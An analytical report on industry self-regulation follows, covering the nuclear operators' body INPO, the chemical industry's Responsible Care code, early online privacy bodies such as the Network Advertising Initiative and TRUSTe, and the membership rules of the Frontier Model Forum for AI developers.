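INPO judged the people in charge. The NRC had long believed it should regulate plants rather than the people who ran them, and it had only reluctantly moved away from that view. Pate could tell a board, as a fellow member of the industry, that its senior managers were the problem. The other utilities provided the panel and then the new nuclear chief.

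The letter seems to have mattered, since Everett and Austin had kept their jobs through more than nine months of shutdown and then left within weeks of the letter. But news of the $58 million loss and the governor's petition came in the same few weeks, and the NRC had already rejected the company's explanation. The NRC later credited the company's improved response to "considerable prodding" by itself and other outside organisations. INPO's grades were fairly clearly not enough by themselves, because two years of them had changed little before the reactors stopped earning money.

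### Is nuclear power safer because of INPO?

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's founding. They produced a little under 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% in most years since the early 2000s. Output partly reflects safety, because a plant with fewer faults has fewer emergency shutdowns. Avoiding shutdowns also saves money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million. Members therefore have a reason to value INPO even without a threat from Congress.

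A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes, modelled INPO's effect on American reactors and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports INPO's claim, but the result depends on an estimate of what would have happened without INPO. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as Lenox and King did for chemical makers.

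Comparing the years before and after 1979 is not much better evidence of INPO's effect. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and owners closed some of their worst plants, which raised the industry average. Camacho notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since 1979, but serious accidents are so rare that a long gap between them is weak evidence about any one cause. INPO probably deserves a real share of the credit, but nobody has measured how much.

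### What INPO missed at Davis-Besse

The absence of accidents also hides a close call. On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches, roughly the area of a postcard, and went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure, was doing so. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, believes a rupture could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island.

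The damage had built up slowly. NRC inspectors traced it to boric acid, which had leaked through cracks and eaten away the steel. The plant had a programme for cleaning and inspecting the lid but for years had failed to carry it out properly. Lochbaum writes that managers repeatedly obstructed the work because of its cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

In a confidential report on the incident, leaked to the *New York Times*, INPO reached a similar conclusion. According to Ideastream, it warned utilities that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that other plants might have the same problem. The warning was candid, but it came after the incident. INPO's evaluations are meant to catch managers who neglect safety to keep a reactor running. Its inspectors may have missed the neglect, or they may have seen it and been unable to get the company to act. Because the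 grades are confidential, outsiders cannot easily find out which.

The regulator, the NRC, did no better, even though its resident inspector had seen evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid during a refuelling stoppage in 2000. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* later produced 51 recommendations for the agency, and senior managers endorsed all but two. An industry inspectorate and a government one are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but both can come to trust the same well-regarded operator, and each may relax because the other is there.

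### The fight over secrecy

Critics had objected to INPO's confidentiality long before Davis-Besse. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on safety incidents, which INPO gave to the agency on condition that it keep them private. The NRC refused, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, and the two sides spent years in court. The dispute did not involve INPO's grades.

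Jackson (1990), in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the trial judge's second ruling on the dispute, set out both cases. The consumer group argued that:

- operators already filed public reports of incidents with the NRC, which often revealed human error and which even INPO accepted as truthful;
- employees had more reason to fear their bosses than the public, yet INPO's reports went to those bosses without protecting the employees' anonymity;
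- the NRC could demand the reports, or use its power over licences to get them.

INPO and the NRC replied that the reports were valuable because they frankly discussed why an incident had happened, including staff members' criticism of themselves and their colleagues. They thought people would be less frank if the public could read the reports. INPO added that its reports never led to discipline for those who spoke to it, and that it would stop voluntarily giving the reports to the NRC if a court made them public.

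Jackson ruled for secrecy because both organisations believed that publication would make people less candid, and he expected them to become "wary allies" if INPO's reports reached the public. He did not claim to know whether that belief was correct, and doubted that more testimony could settle the question. The following year an appeal panel reversed him (U.S. Department of Justice, *FOIA Update*, 1991). In 1992 the full appeals court sided with INPO by seven votes to four. Buckley's majority opinion held that the government may keep information confidential if a business provided it voluntarily and would not normally publish it. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent.

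The industry has a stronger argument for keeping the reports at issue in court confidential than the grades, because an engineer explaining a mistake may well need privacy. It is harder to see why people living near a plant should not know that INPO has placed it in the lowest category, especially when its competitors and its insurer do. Publicity also seems to have helped at Peach Bottom, where the president resigned after Pate's letter came out, and INPO's members kept cooperating. But one published letter is weak evidence of what would happen if every grade were public. Companies might fight over each one, and INPO might become reluctant to give a 5.

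### Do AI developers share the conditions that made INPO possible?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission asked whether offshore oil companies could copy INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, one difference the commission identified was the size of the nuclear industry, which then had only 26 utilities running reactors on 66 sites. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so each should find it easy to see what the others are doing and hard to go unnoticed itself. But the group of frontier developers is less stable. A reactor takes years to build and cannot start without a licence, so INPO always knew whom to recruit, while a new AI company can reach the frontier before anyone persuades it to join an industry body.

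In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory, at prices that state officials approved, so a nuclear operator lost no sales by telling another how it had prevented a fault. It could even lend a neighbour a senior executive. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and details of how a model works or fails can be commercially valuable. Competition need not rule out an arrangement like INPO's, since INPO kept its members when some states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s. But competition may matter more when a body is starting than once its members depend on it.

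AI developers are less exposed to one another's accidents than nuclear operators are. The oil spill commission thought that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers, and nuclear power offers good evidence for this. Camacho points out that the Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to close its own reactors. A disaster involving one company's model could likewise bring strict rules for every AI developer. But if customers blamed only that company, they could switch to its rivals within days, and those rivals might gain from the accident.

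A licensing regulator is the condition that AI developers in the United States most clearly lack. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its developer can operate it, whereas the NRC must approve a reactor. If a body like INPO gave an AI company its lowest grade for two years, the company could keep selling its product, as Philadelphia Electric did until March 1987. Insurers or large customers might substitute for the regulator, but only if they were willing to refuse business.

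How much INPO depends on the NRC may soon become clear. The NRC is following White House instructions to cut back its oversight, and Nieh has defended plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Meanwhile, dozens of new companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build reactors. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, though another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Most of the newcomers have yet to run a reactor, so it is early to call them free riders. Aalo Atomics told Camacho that it could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

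## What did the chemical industry's safety code achieve without penalties?

Responsible Care, the chemical makers' code, ran in the United States for 17 years before its members had to let outside auditors check whether they followed it. Its record therefore gives some idea of what an industry body can do with very little power to punish. Its effects are also easier to measure than INPO's, because most chemical companies never joined and economists could compare members with non-members. They found no sign that the code reduced pollution, though it may have prevented accidents.

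### From Bhopal to a code

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue" (quoted in Barnett and King). Insurers seemed to agree, as managers complained that underwriters had become wary of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

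The share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

Responsible Care began in Canada in 1985, with the chemical company Dow and the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association. According to the book *Voluntary Codes*, the Canadian version had six codes with 152 elements, and a process for verifying that companies followed them. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), since renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The CMA made participation a condition of membership, so a company that wanted the association's lobbying had to sign up to the code. In many other countries, chemical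 companies could belong to the national association without signing up.

The CMA had about 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output. It traced its origins to a group of sulphuric acid producers who organised in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government distrust or think unsafe. The researcher Givel used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

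### What members had to do

The CMA gave its members ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and the care of products after sale. Together they listed more than 100 management practices, which specified the procedures and specialists a company should have but not the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to cut. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

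Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the CMA. The association's board, made up of chemical executives, had a stated policy of expelling any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had not expelled any by 2000, when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law made other penalties risky. A board member called the CMA's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": the most it did was contact slow companies and offer to help them.

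Members had agreed to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this by telephoning 192 of their facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*), which is about 19 of the 192 facilities. In 1996 the association introduced peer review, in which people from other companies examined how a member managed its programme but did not check whether it was breaking the law. When the campaign group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

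### Emissions inside and outside the association

King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their releases of listed chemicals. Membership rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

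King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because the register covers both war gases and food colouring and a simple total in pounds would have been misleading. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency report under federal law, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant with a given number of employees in a given branch of the industry would normally release that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual releases and that estimate, so a large fibre plant did not score worse than a maker of industrial gases merely because it was bigger and in a more polluting branch. They averaged the plants' scores for each company and measured how the average changed from year to year.

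Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year after King and Lenox allowed for each company's starting score, size, sector, public profile and dependence on chemicals. When they compared companies with their own records before and after joining or leaving, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left, so this comparison rested on little data. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

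A member could still truthfully report large cuts, because the whole industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. But almost all the acceleration after 1990 came from non-members, whose annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it did some good by making it uncomfortable to stay out, but a comparison of members with non-members would treat that benefit as evidence against the programme.

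### Did poor performers join for cover?

Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the least desirable participants, such as companies with bad records looking for protection. The code was vulnerable to this because outsiders could not easily tell its signatories apart.

King and Lenox found that members in 1990 released more pollution than non-members of similar size in the same industries, and also tended to work in dirtier industries. This is only weak evidence of adverse selection, because most of those companies had presumably joined the CMA before the code existed and so can't have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, and they were dirtier than those that stayed out. But King and Lenox did not see dirty companies rushing to join the programme or clean ones rushing to leave.

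A company with a poor record may also join because it has the most to learn. Or members may have measured their releases more carefully than non-members did, which would make them appear to pollute more. Companies with well-known names or brands and those that depended most on chemicals were also more likely to belong, and they had the most to lose from damage to the industry's shared reputation.

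If dirtier companies join, a simple comparison may make the code look responsible for problems they already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would put its Louisiana plant in the programme too, but that pressure would give Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute more than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, membership is the likely cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used companies' membership of the association before the code existed to predict which would take part.

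A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 found that, on average, membership in the safety code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions. One possible reason is that companies made less effort once the code had eased public pressure on them.

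The size of this effect is doubtful. The economists assumed that what a company does at one plant doesn't affect its others. Membership would look worse than it was if a company spent its clean-up budget in New Jersey and neglected Louisiana, and better if it carried a cleaner process from one plant to the other. In the earlier version, which covered fewer plants, membership raised air pollution per employee by 7–9%, and only in some of the calculations. Without any adjustment, air pollution per employee had fallen faster at members' plants, by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% elsewhere. The finding of harm therefore depends on how well the economists matched similar plants. The finding that membership brought no improvement is more secure, because King and Lenox had reached it by a different method.

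### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion about safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted work accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with non-members with similar observable characteristics, the estimate dropped to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller effect would have saved $180 million a year. The 69% figure is unreliable because the two estimates differ by a factor of more than four, but both methods found that membership reduced accidents.

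Peer pressure may explain part of this. *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry* (Rees, 1997) treats Responsible Care as the leading example of an industry association regulating its members' environmental conduct. The CMA held thousands of meetings and forums a year, where the better companies could identify those lagging behind and press them to improve. A chief executive whose company lagged could be embarrassed in front of other chief executives, much as at INPO's conferences.

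Pressure of this kind probably works better on accidents than on emissions. Other executives hear about an explosion, but they may not notice that a competitor cut its releases by 3% when it could have managed 6%. Accidents also cost a company money immediately. Barnett and King found that an accident with an average number of injuries lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and that a worker's death lowered it by another 2.6%. Companies therefore already had good reason to follow advice on preventing accidents.

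Some evidence counts against the peer-pressure account. A study of 16 facilities, which King and Lenox cite, found that the code most influenced companies that already had environmental programmes. If executives were shaming laggards into action, the companies that had done least should have changed most. Rees himself, comparing the chemical makers with INPO, called the federal nuclear regulator the "gorilla in the closet", and the CMA had no equivalent.

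Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to other companies' shares once the code was in place, which may explain why members kept paying for it. Barnett and King attribute the smaller damage mainly to reassurance. The association upgraded an emergency centre that put fire crews in touch with chemical experts, and one city manager said after visiting an Exxon plant that he no longer had the fears he once did. If members really were having fewer serious accidents, some of that reassurance was justified.

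The safety benefit seems to have faded. Li and colleagues applied a similar test to 1995 through 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the code had helped only early adopters in its early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### The auditors arrive

By 2002 the code was losing its value to the companies that had signed it. Government regulation had caught up with its requirements, it was losing outside supporters, and some members had begun to distinguish themselves from the programme. That June the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply to King and Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would have outside verification. The industry also pointed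 out that the recent World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

Members had to begin obtaining certificates in 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise. He also says that participants became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

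Two later studies found no statistically significant effect of third-party certification on emissions or accidents. Both compared changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

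The auditors certified a company's management practices, not a reduction in its releases. Members also knew from 2002 that certification was coming, and any that improved early would have made the change after 2005 look smaller. The data stop in 2010, after only two rounds of certificates, so both studies could have missed a slower effect.

Responsible Care shows that an industry code can last for decades without improving conduct, at least on pollution. The industry made its rules stricter 17 years after adopting the code, when the code was losing credibility, but evidence up to 2010 suggests that the change did not make members measurably cleaner or safer.

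### What would a similar test of the Forum need?

King and Lenox warned that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries, because few have to report so much to the public. To judge the Forum, which also has no real sanctions, researchers would need a measure of harm or risk that someone other than the Forum records in the same way for members and non-members. Useful measures would be how often the same outside testers can get dangerous help from each company's models, or how many thefts and serious misuses each company suffers. Counting published frontier safety frameworks would not work, because frameworks, like the chemical codes, describe procedures rather than results. Researchers would have to weight the test results and incidents by severity, as King and Lenox weighted chemicals by toxicity, and allow for how capable each model is, because a failed safeguard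 matters more on a stronger model.

They would also need records from before each company joined. For the four founders, that means before July 2023, when models were much weaker, so companies that joined later would be better cases to study. If, unlike in the chemical industry, the most careful developers were the ones that joined, members would look safer than non-members even if the Forum had changed nothing.

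The greatest obstacle is the small number of companies. King and Lenox studied about 1,500, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. Studying many models from each developer would not help much, because the same staff, with the same habits, make all of a company's models. Instead of statistics, researchers may have to use detailed evidence about particular decisions, such as records showing that a developer delayed a release or added a safeguard because other members objected. The campaigners' telephone survey would be easier to copy. Researchers could ask every developer inside and outside the Forum the same questions about what it has promised to disclose, then repeat the survey a few years later.

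## What happened to online privacy bodies when regulators lost interest?

American chemical makers kept their safety code for decades, but most of the bodies that promised to protect Americans' privacy online lasted only a few years. Data and advertising companies founded them between 1997 and 2000, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was considering whether to ask Congress for a privacy law. The FTC asked for one in 2000, but its new chairman dropped the request in 2001. By the end of 2002, two of the four main bodies had closed, a third was no longer visibly active, and the fourth was down to two full members.

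Of the four American cases, this sequence is the clearest evidence that firms stop paying for self-regulation once the threat of regulation passes. It is not conclusive, because the dot-com crash ruined many internet companies over the same period.

### Four bodies in four years

The FTC could sue a company that broke its own privacy promises, but it had no effective way to issue general privacy rules. Gellman and Dixon (2011) point out in *Many Failures* that this inclined the agency to favour voluntary schemes, since its only alternative was to ask Congress for a law that might not pass.

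The Individual Reference Services Group (IRSG) came first, in June 1997. Its 14 members sold information used to identify or locate people, and included the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian and the data company Acxiom. They agreed to restrict the sale of non-public information about individuals and to supply it only to other look-up services that followed the same principles. A service that broke the principles would have lost access to members' data, a sanction few trade bodies have. The FTC advised Congress to give the principles a chance, though it noted that people would still have no way to check the public records these companies held about them.

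Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, created the Online Privacy Alliance (OPA) in 1998 with more than 60 companies and associations. The OPA published guidelines, including about 530 words on privacy policies, and cited the growing number of websites with such policies as a sign that self-regulation worked.

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) was for companies that place advertisements on many websites. They could follow a person from site to site with a cookie, a small file stored in the person's browser that the advertiser recognises later. The FTC invited these companies to discuss self-regulation in the spring of 1999, and they announced the NAI at an FTC workshop that November. Under the principles they published in July 2000, members could not target advertisements using sensitive medical or financial details about identifiable people. They also needed a person's consent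 before attaching the person's name to browsing records they had already collected anonymously. Anyone who objected to the targeting could ask for an "opt-out cookie", which signalled the network to stop.

*The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007) describes how the companies negotiated these principles with the FTC and left out privacy groups until seven senators objected. Some groups then saw a mock-up of the text eight days before its release but could not keep a copy.

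The Privacy Leadership Initiative (PLI) was mostly a publicity campaign. IBM, Ford, AT&T, Procter & Gamble and others set it up in June 2000, a month after the FTC asked Congress for a law. In 2001 they announced they would spend $30–40 million showing consumers how technology could protect their privacy.

### The FTC asks for a law, then stops asking

In May 2000 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation alone had not protected people online. Its survey had found that only 20% of the busiest commercial websites followed all four of the agency's basic principles: tell visitors what data the site collects, offer them a choice about it, let them see it and keep it secure (announcement reproduced by International Information Programs, 2000).

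The commissioners voted three to two, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), the report containing the request. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected that the majority had abandoned self-regulation without good reason. But at a hearing three days after the report came out, most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in some kind of legislation, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

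In July the FTC (2000) unanimously praised the NAI's principles and again asked for a law to back them up. NAI members then accounted for more than 90% of network advertising revenue. But the FTC warned that a voluntary scheme could not deal with bad actors, new entrants or companies that dropped out.

Congress had still not passed such a law when Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* on 4 October, Muris (2001) argued that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws". He said that nobody knew enough about what a privacy law would cost, and that this mattered more now that the internet was growing more slowly. He also credited the industry with progress. The share of websites with a privacy notice had risen from 2% to 62% in two years, which suggests that the threat of a law had at least changed what companies published.

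Muris remained interested in privacy itself. He planned to increase the FTC's resources for it by 50%, proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketing, and promised to pursue companies that broke their own privacy policies. But as one critic of the speech noted in ClickZ's *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda*, no law required a website to post a policy. If the FTC punished only broken promises, a cautious company had a reason to promise less, or to leave a body that made promises on its behalf.

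### Closures and departures

The IRSG announced its closure in September 2001, shortly before Muris's speech. Its lawyer, Ron Plesser, said that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, now regulated the information its members handled, so a voluntary programme no longer made sense. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive. They note that the act applied to financial institutions, not look-up services, and was already almost two years old. They cite unidentified reports from the time that members had lost interest because they no longer felt threatened.

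Plesser's position is partly defensible because he was talking about the information, not the companies, and a law that limits what banks may pass on can affect a data broker that gets information from them. Muris also described experience with the act's privacy notices as recent, so the law may have had little practical effect until that year. But the act did not require the IRSG's members to keep the promises they were abandoning.

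When the PLI closed, it said it was transferring its work to established business groups. In mid-2002 it handed its website to BBBOnLine, the internet arm of the Better Business Bureaus, which handle consumer complaints about companies. The OPA never announced that it was closing, but it reported almost no activity of its own after 2001. In May 2011 its website still listed a member company that no longer existed.

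The NAI's decline is the easiest to follow, because Dixon reconstructed its membership from archived copies of its website:

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | None |
| November 2000 | 12 | None |
| November 2001 | 5 (one suspended) | None |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
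| August 2007 | 10 | None |

Companies left and rejoined with no apparent penalty, and the NAI had no outside enforcer like the nuclear operators' insurer.

### How much did the dot-com crash explain?

The crash left advertising networks with less money for dues, so the NAI would probably have shrunk whatever the FTC did. Mergers also make the drop in membership look larger than it was. The NAI counted NetGravity separately in 2000 even though DoubleClick owned it, and two other members, 24/7 Media and Real Media, later merged.

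But some of the companies that gave up full membership were still in business. 24/7 and another network, L90, still wanted to appear on the NAI's list, but by November 2002 they had moved down to associate membership, a new grade that did not require them to follow the principles. 24/7 became a full member again in 2004.

The crash is a poor explanation for the end of the PLI and the IRSG. Their members included large, established companies such as Ford, IBM, Procter & Gamble, Equifax and Experian, which could have kept both bodies going if they had thought it worthwhile.

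TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, is a rough comparison. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, counted 1,550 certified sites in January 2001 and 1,208 two years later, a drop of 22%. Over roughly the same period, the NAI lost ten of its 12 full members. Advertising networks probably suffered more in the dot-com crash than the average website, so politics may not explain the whole difference.

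Muris's speech alone cannot have caused the NAI's decline, so the timing also fits the usual story less neatly. By November 2001, only weeks after the speech, the NAI had already shrunk from 12 full members to five. Most people following the debate still expected Congress to vote on a privacy bill, probably in 2002, according to eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation*. The attacks of 11 September had also turned attention to security. In the pre-emption model, though, firms cut back as soon as they think a law has become less likely. The crash probably pushed companies to save money, and privacy dues were easier to cut when a law seemed further off.

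### Signs that a body is fading

The records of these bodies suggest five signs that researchers can look for in other industries:

- Members leave, or the body creates a looser grade to keep them. By 2005 the NAI had more than twice as many associates as full members. A useful count includes only companies that must follow the rules, and compares them with the whole trade. In 2007 Alan Chapell, an advertising specialist, put full members at about 10 of at least 50 companies that targeted people by their behaviour. Market share matters too, because one large network can show more advertisements than dozens of small ones, and DoubleClick never left.
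- The rules cover less of what the industry does, even if nobody rewrites them. The NAI kept its principles of 2000 while advertisers found new ways to recognise a browser, such as "Flash cookies", which video software stored in a separate folder. An opt-out cookie did not stop tracking by these methods, though Dixon did not know whether NAI members used them.
- Promised audits stop or never start. NAI members had agreed to submit to an outside enforcement programme or publish independent audits. They chose TRUSTe as the enforcer, but Dixon found no public evidence that it ever audited them.
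- The body says less about complaints and breaches. In 2002 TRUSTe published the number of complaints it received about the NAI, with a breakdown by subject. From 2003 it counted only those it had resolved, from 2005 it gave only a total, and from September 2006 it published nothing about them. In 2005 TRUSTe was itself an associate member of the NAI.
- Income and staff shrink. Gellman and Dixon found that privacy bodies were typically underfunded and that industry money sometimes dried up quickly. They give no staff numbers, but the tax returns of an American non-profit usually show what it earns and what it spends on salaries.

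Any one of these signs can have an innocent cause. TRUSTe recorded 66 disputes about the NAI in December 2005 but only three in August 2006, so it may have dropped the category because there was little left to report. Dixon responds that TRUSTe could have published a zero. Innocent explanations are harder to find when several signs appear together, as they did at the NAI.

### Could people trust a privacy seal?

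Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School suspected that TRUSTe's seal suffered from adverse selection, the problem King and Lenox had looked for among chemical makers.

Edelman tested this with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. Its software gave a new email address to each website that asked for one and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with TRUSTe's seal failed, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained both when he allowed for the sites' popularity and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail than a simple page of text.

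TRUSTe (2006), replying to an earlier version of the study, said that 12% of applicants did not earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It accused SiteAdvisor of sometimes erring towards rating sites untrustworthy, and said it had publicly expelled one company, Gratis Internet, after complaints. It also said that one of the four certified sites Edelman had criticised by name was listed only because of a database error, and that two others had left the programme. In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, acknowledged that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out.

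The two sides disagreed partly because TRUSTe checked mainly whether a site disclosed what it did with personal information and offered people a choice, while Edelman measured what happened to people who used the site. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses, and a single test address there received 485 messages a week. The seal could be accurate about a site's policy and still mislead visitors who took it as a sign of good conduct.

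The seal also attracted worse sites over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman had to assume that the earlier sites behaved in 1998 as they did when SiteAdvisor later tested them, so the trend is less certain than the 2006 comparison.

TRUSTe's customers believed the seal brought in business, so they had a reason to stay whatever Congress did. TRUSTe was durable, but Edelman's results give little reason to think it was effective.

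BBBOnLine ran a stricter privacy seal that required independent verification and made companies accept its procedure for settling disputes. Only three of its 287 sites in Edelman's data failed, though the number is too small to rule out chance. The programme had attracted only 244 companies by 2000, and it stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that it required more than most companies were willing to do. Its end does not fit the theory that privacy bodies rise and fall with the regulator's attention, because the FTC returned to the subject in 2007.

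### The FTC returns

In November 2007 the FTC held a two-day meeting on behavioural advertising, where the World Privacy Forum, Dixon's organisation, gave evidence of the NAI's failures. In April 2008 the NAI published draft new principles and gave the public 45 days to comment, which it had not done in 2000. It adopted the revised code around the end of 2008. Two months later the FTC issued its own guidelines, and Commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked, according to CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*.

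The number of full NAI members had begun to recover in 2004, three years before the meeting, so the revival of online advertising probably brought some companies back. But the NAI did not update its principles until the FTC was paying attention again, so its rules followed the FTC's attention more closely than its membership did.

Gellman and Dixon wrote in 2011 that nobody could judge the new NAI fairly until regulatory pressure had faded again. The World Privacy Forum's founder later praised the NAI's 2013 code as "remarkable", according to the encyclopedia article *Network Advertising Initiative*, but this does not show that members followed the code. The IRSG and the PLI no longer exist, and the OPA had closed its membership by 2011. Only the NAI returned to active work, and it was still updating its rules in August 2015.

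## Who belongs to the Forum, who pays for it and who controls it?

Companies could leave the Network Advertising Initiative without penalty, and two years after its peak, ten of its 12 full members had left. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, requires companies that join to agree to support it financially for at least three years. It is a small body, with six known members and income of $3 million in its fiscal year 2025. Only employees of its members sit on its board.

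### Who has joined?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the Forum's only members for nearly ten months. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which lists announcements up to July 2026 and shows no members joining after them.

An applicant has to meet three criteria, which appeared on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page in June 2025:

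- It must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a track record on safety. It has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and show that it reviews models for safety throughout their life. It must also support research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
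- It must intend to contribute, by taking part in workshops and other activities and by helping to fund the Forum's safety work for three years or more.

It is hard for outsiders to judge whether a company meets the safety criterion. The company must show that its reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", but not that a review has ever done so. Like the chemical makers' code, the criterion mostly covers procedures rather than results. Still, a developer that publishes nothing about how it handles dangerous capabilities could not meet it.

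The Forum has relaxed its requirement on capability. Google's version of the founding announcement opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum said they had been required to show that they were building towards such models or deploying them. The looser wording suits cloud companies, which sell other developers' models as well as their own. It also lets the Forum recruit a company before it reaches the frontier, when its safety practices are probably easier to change.

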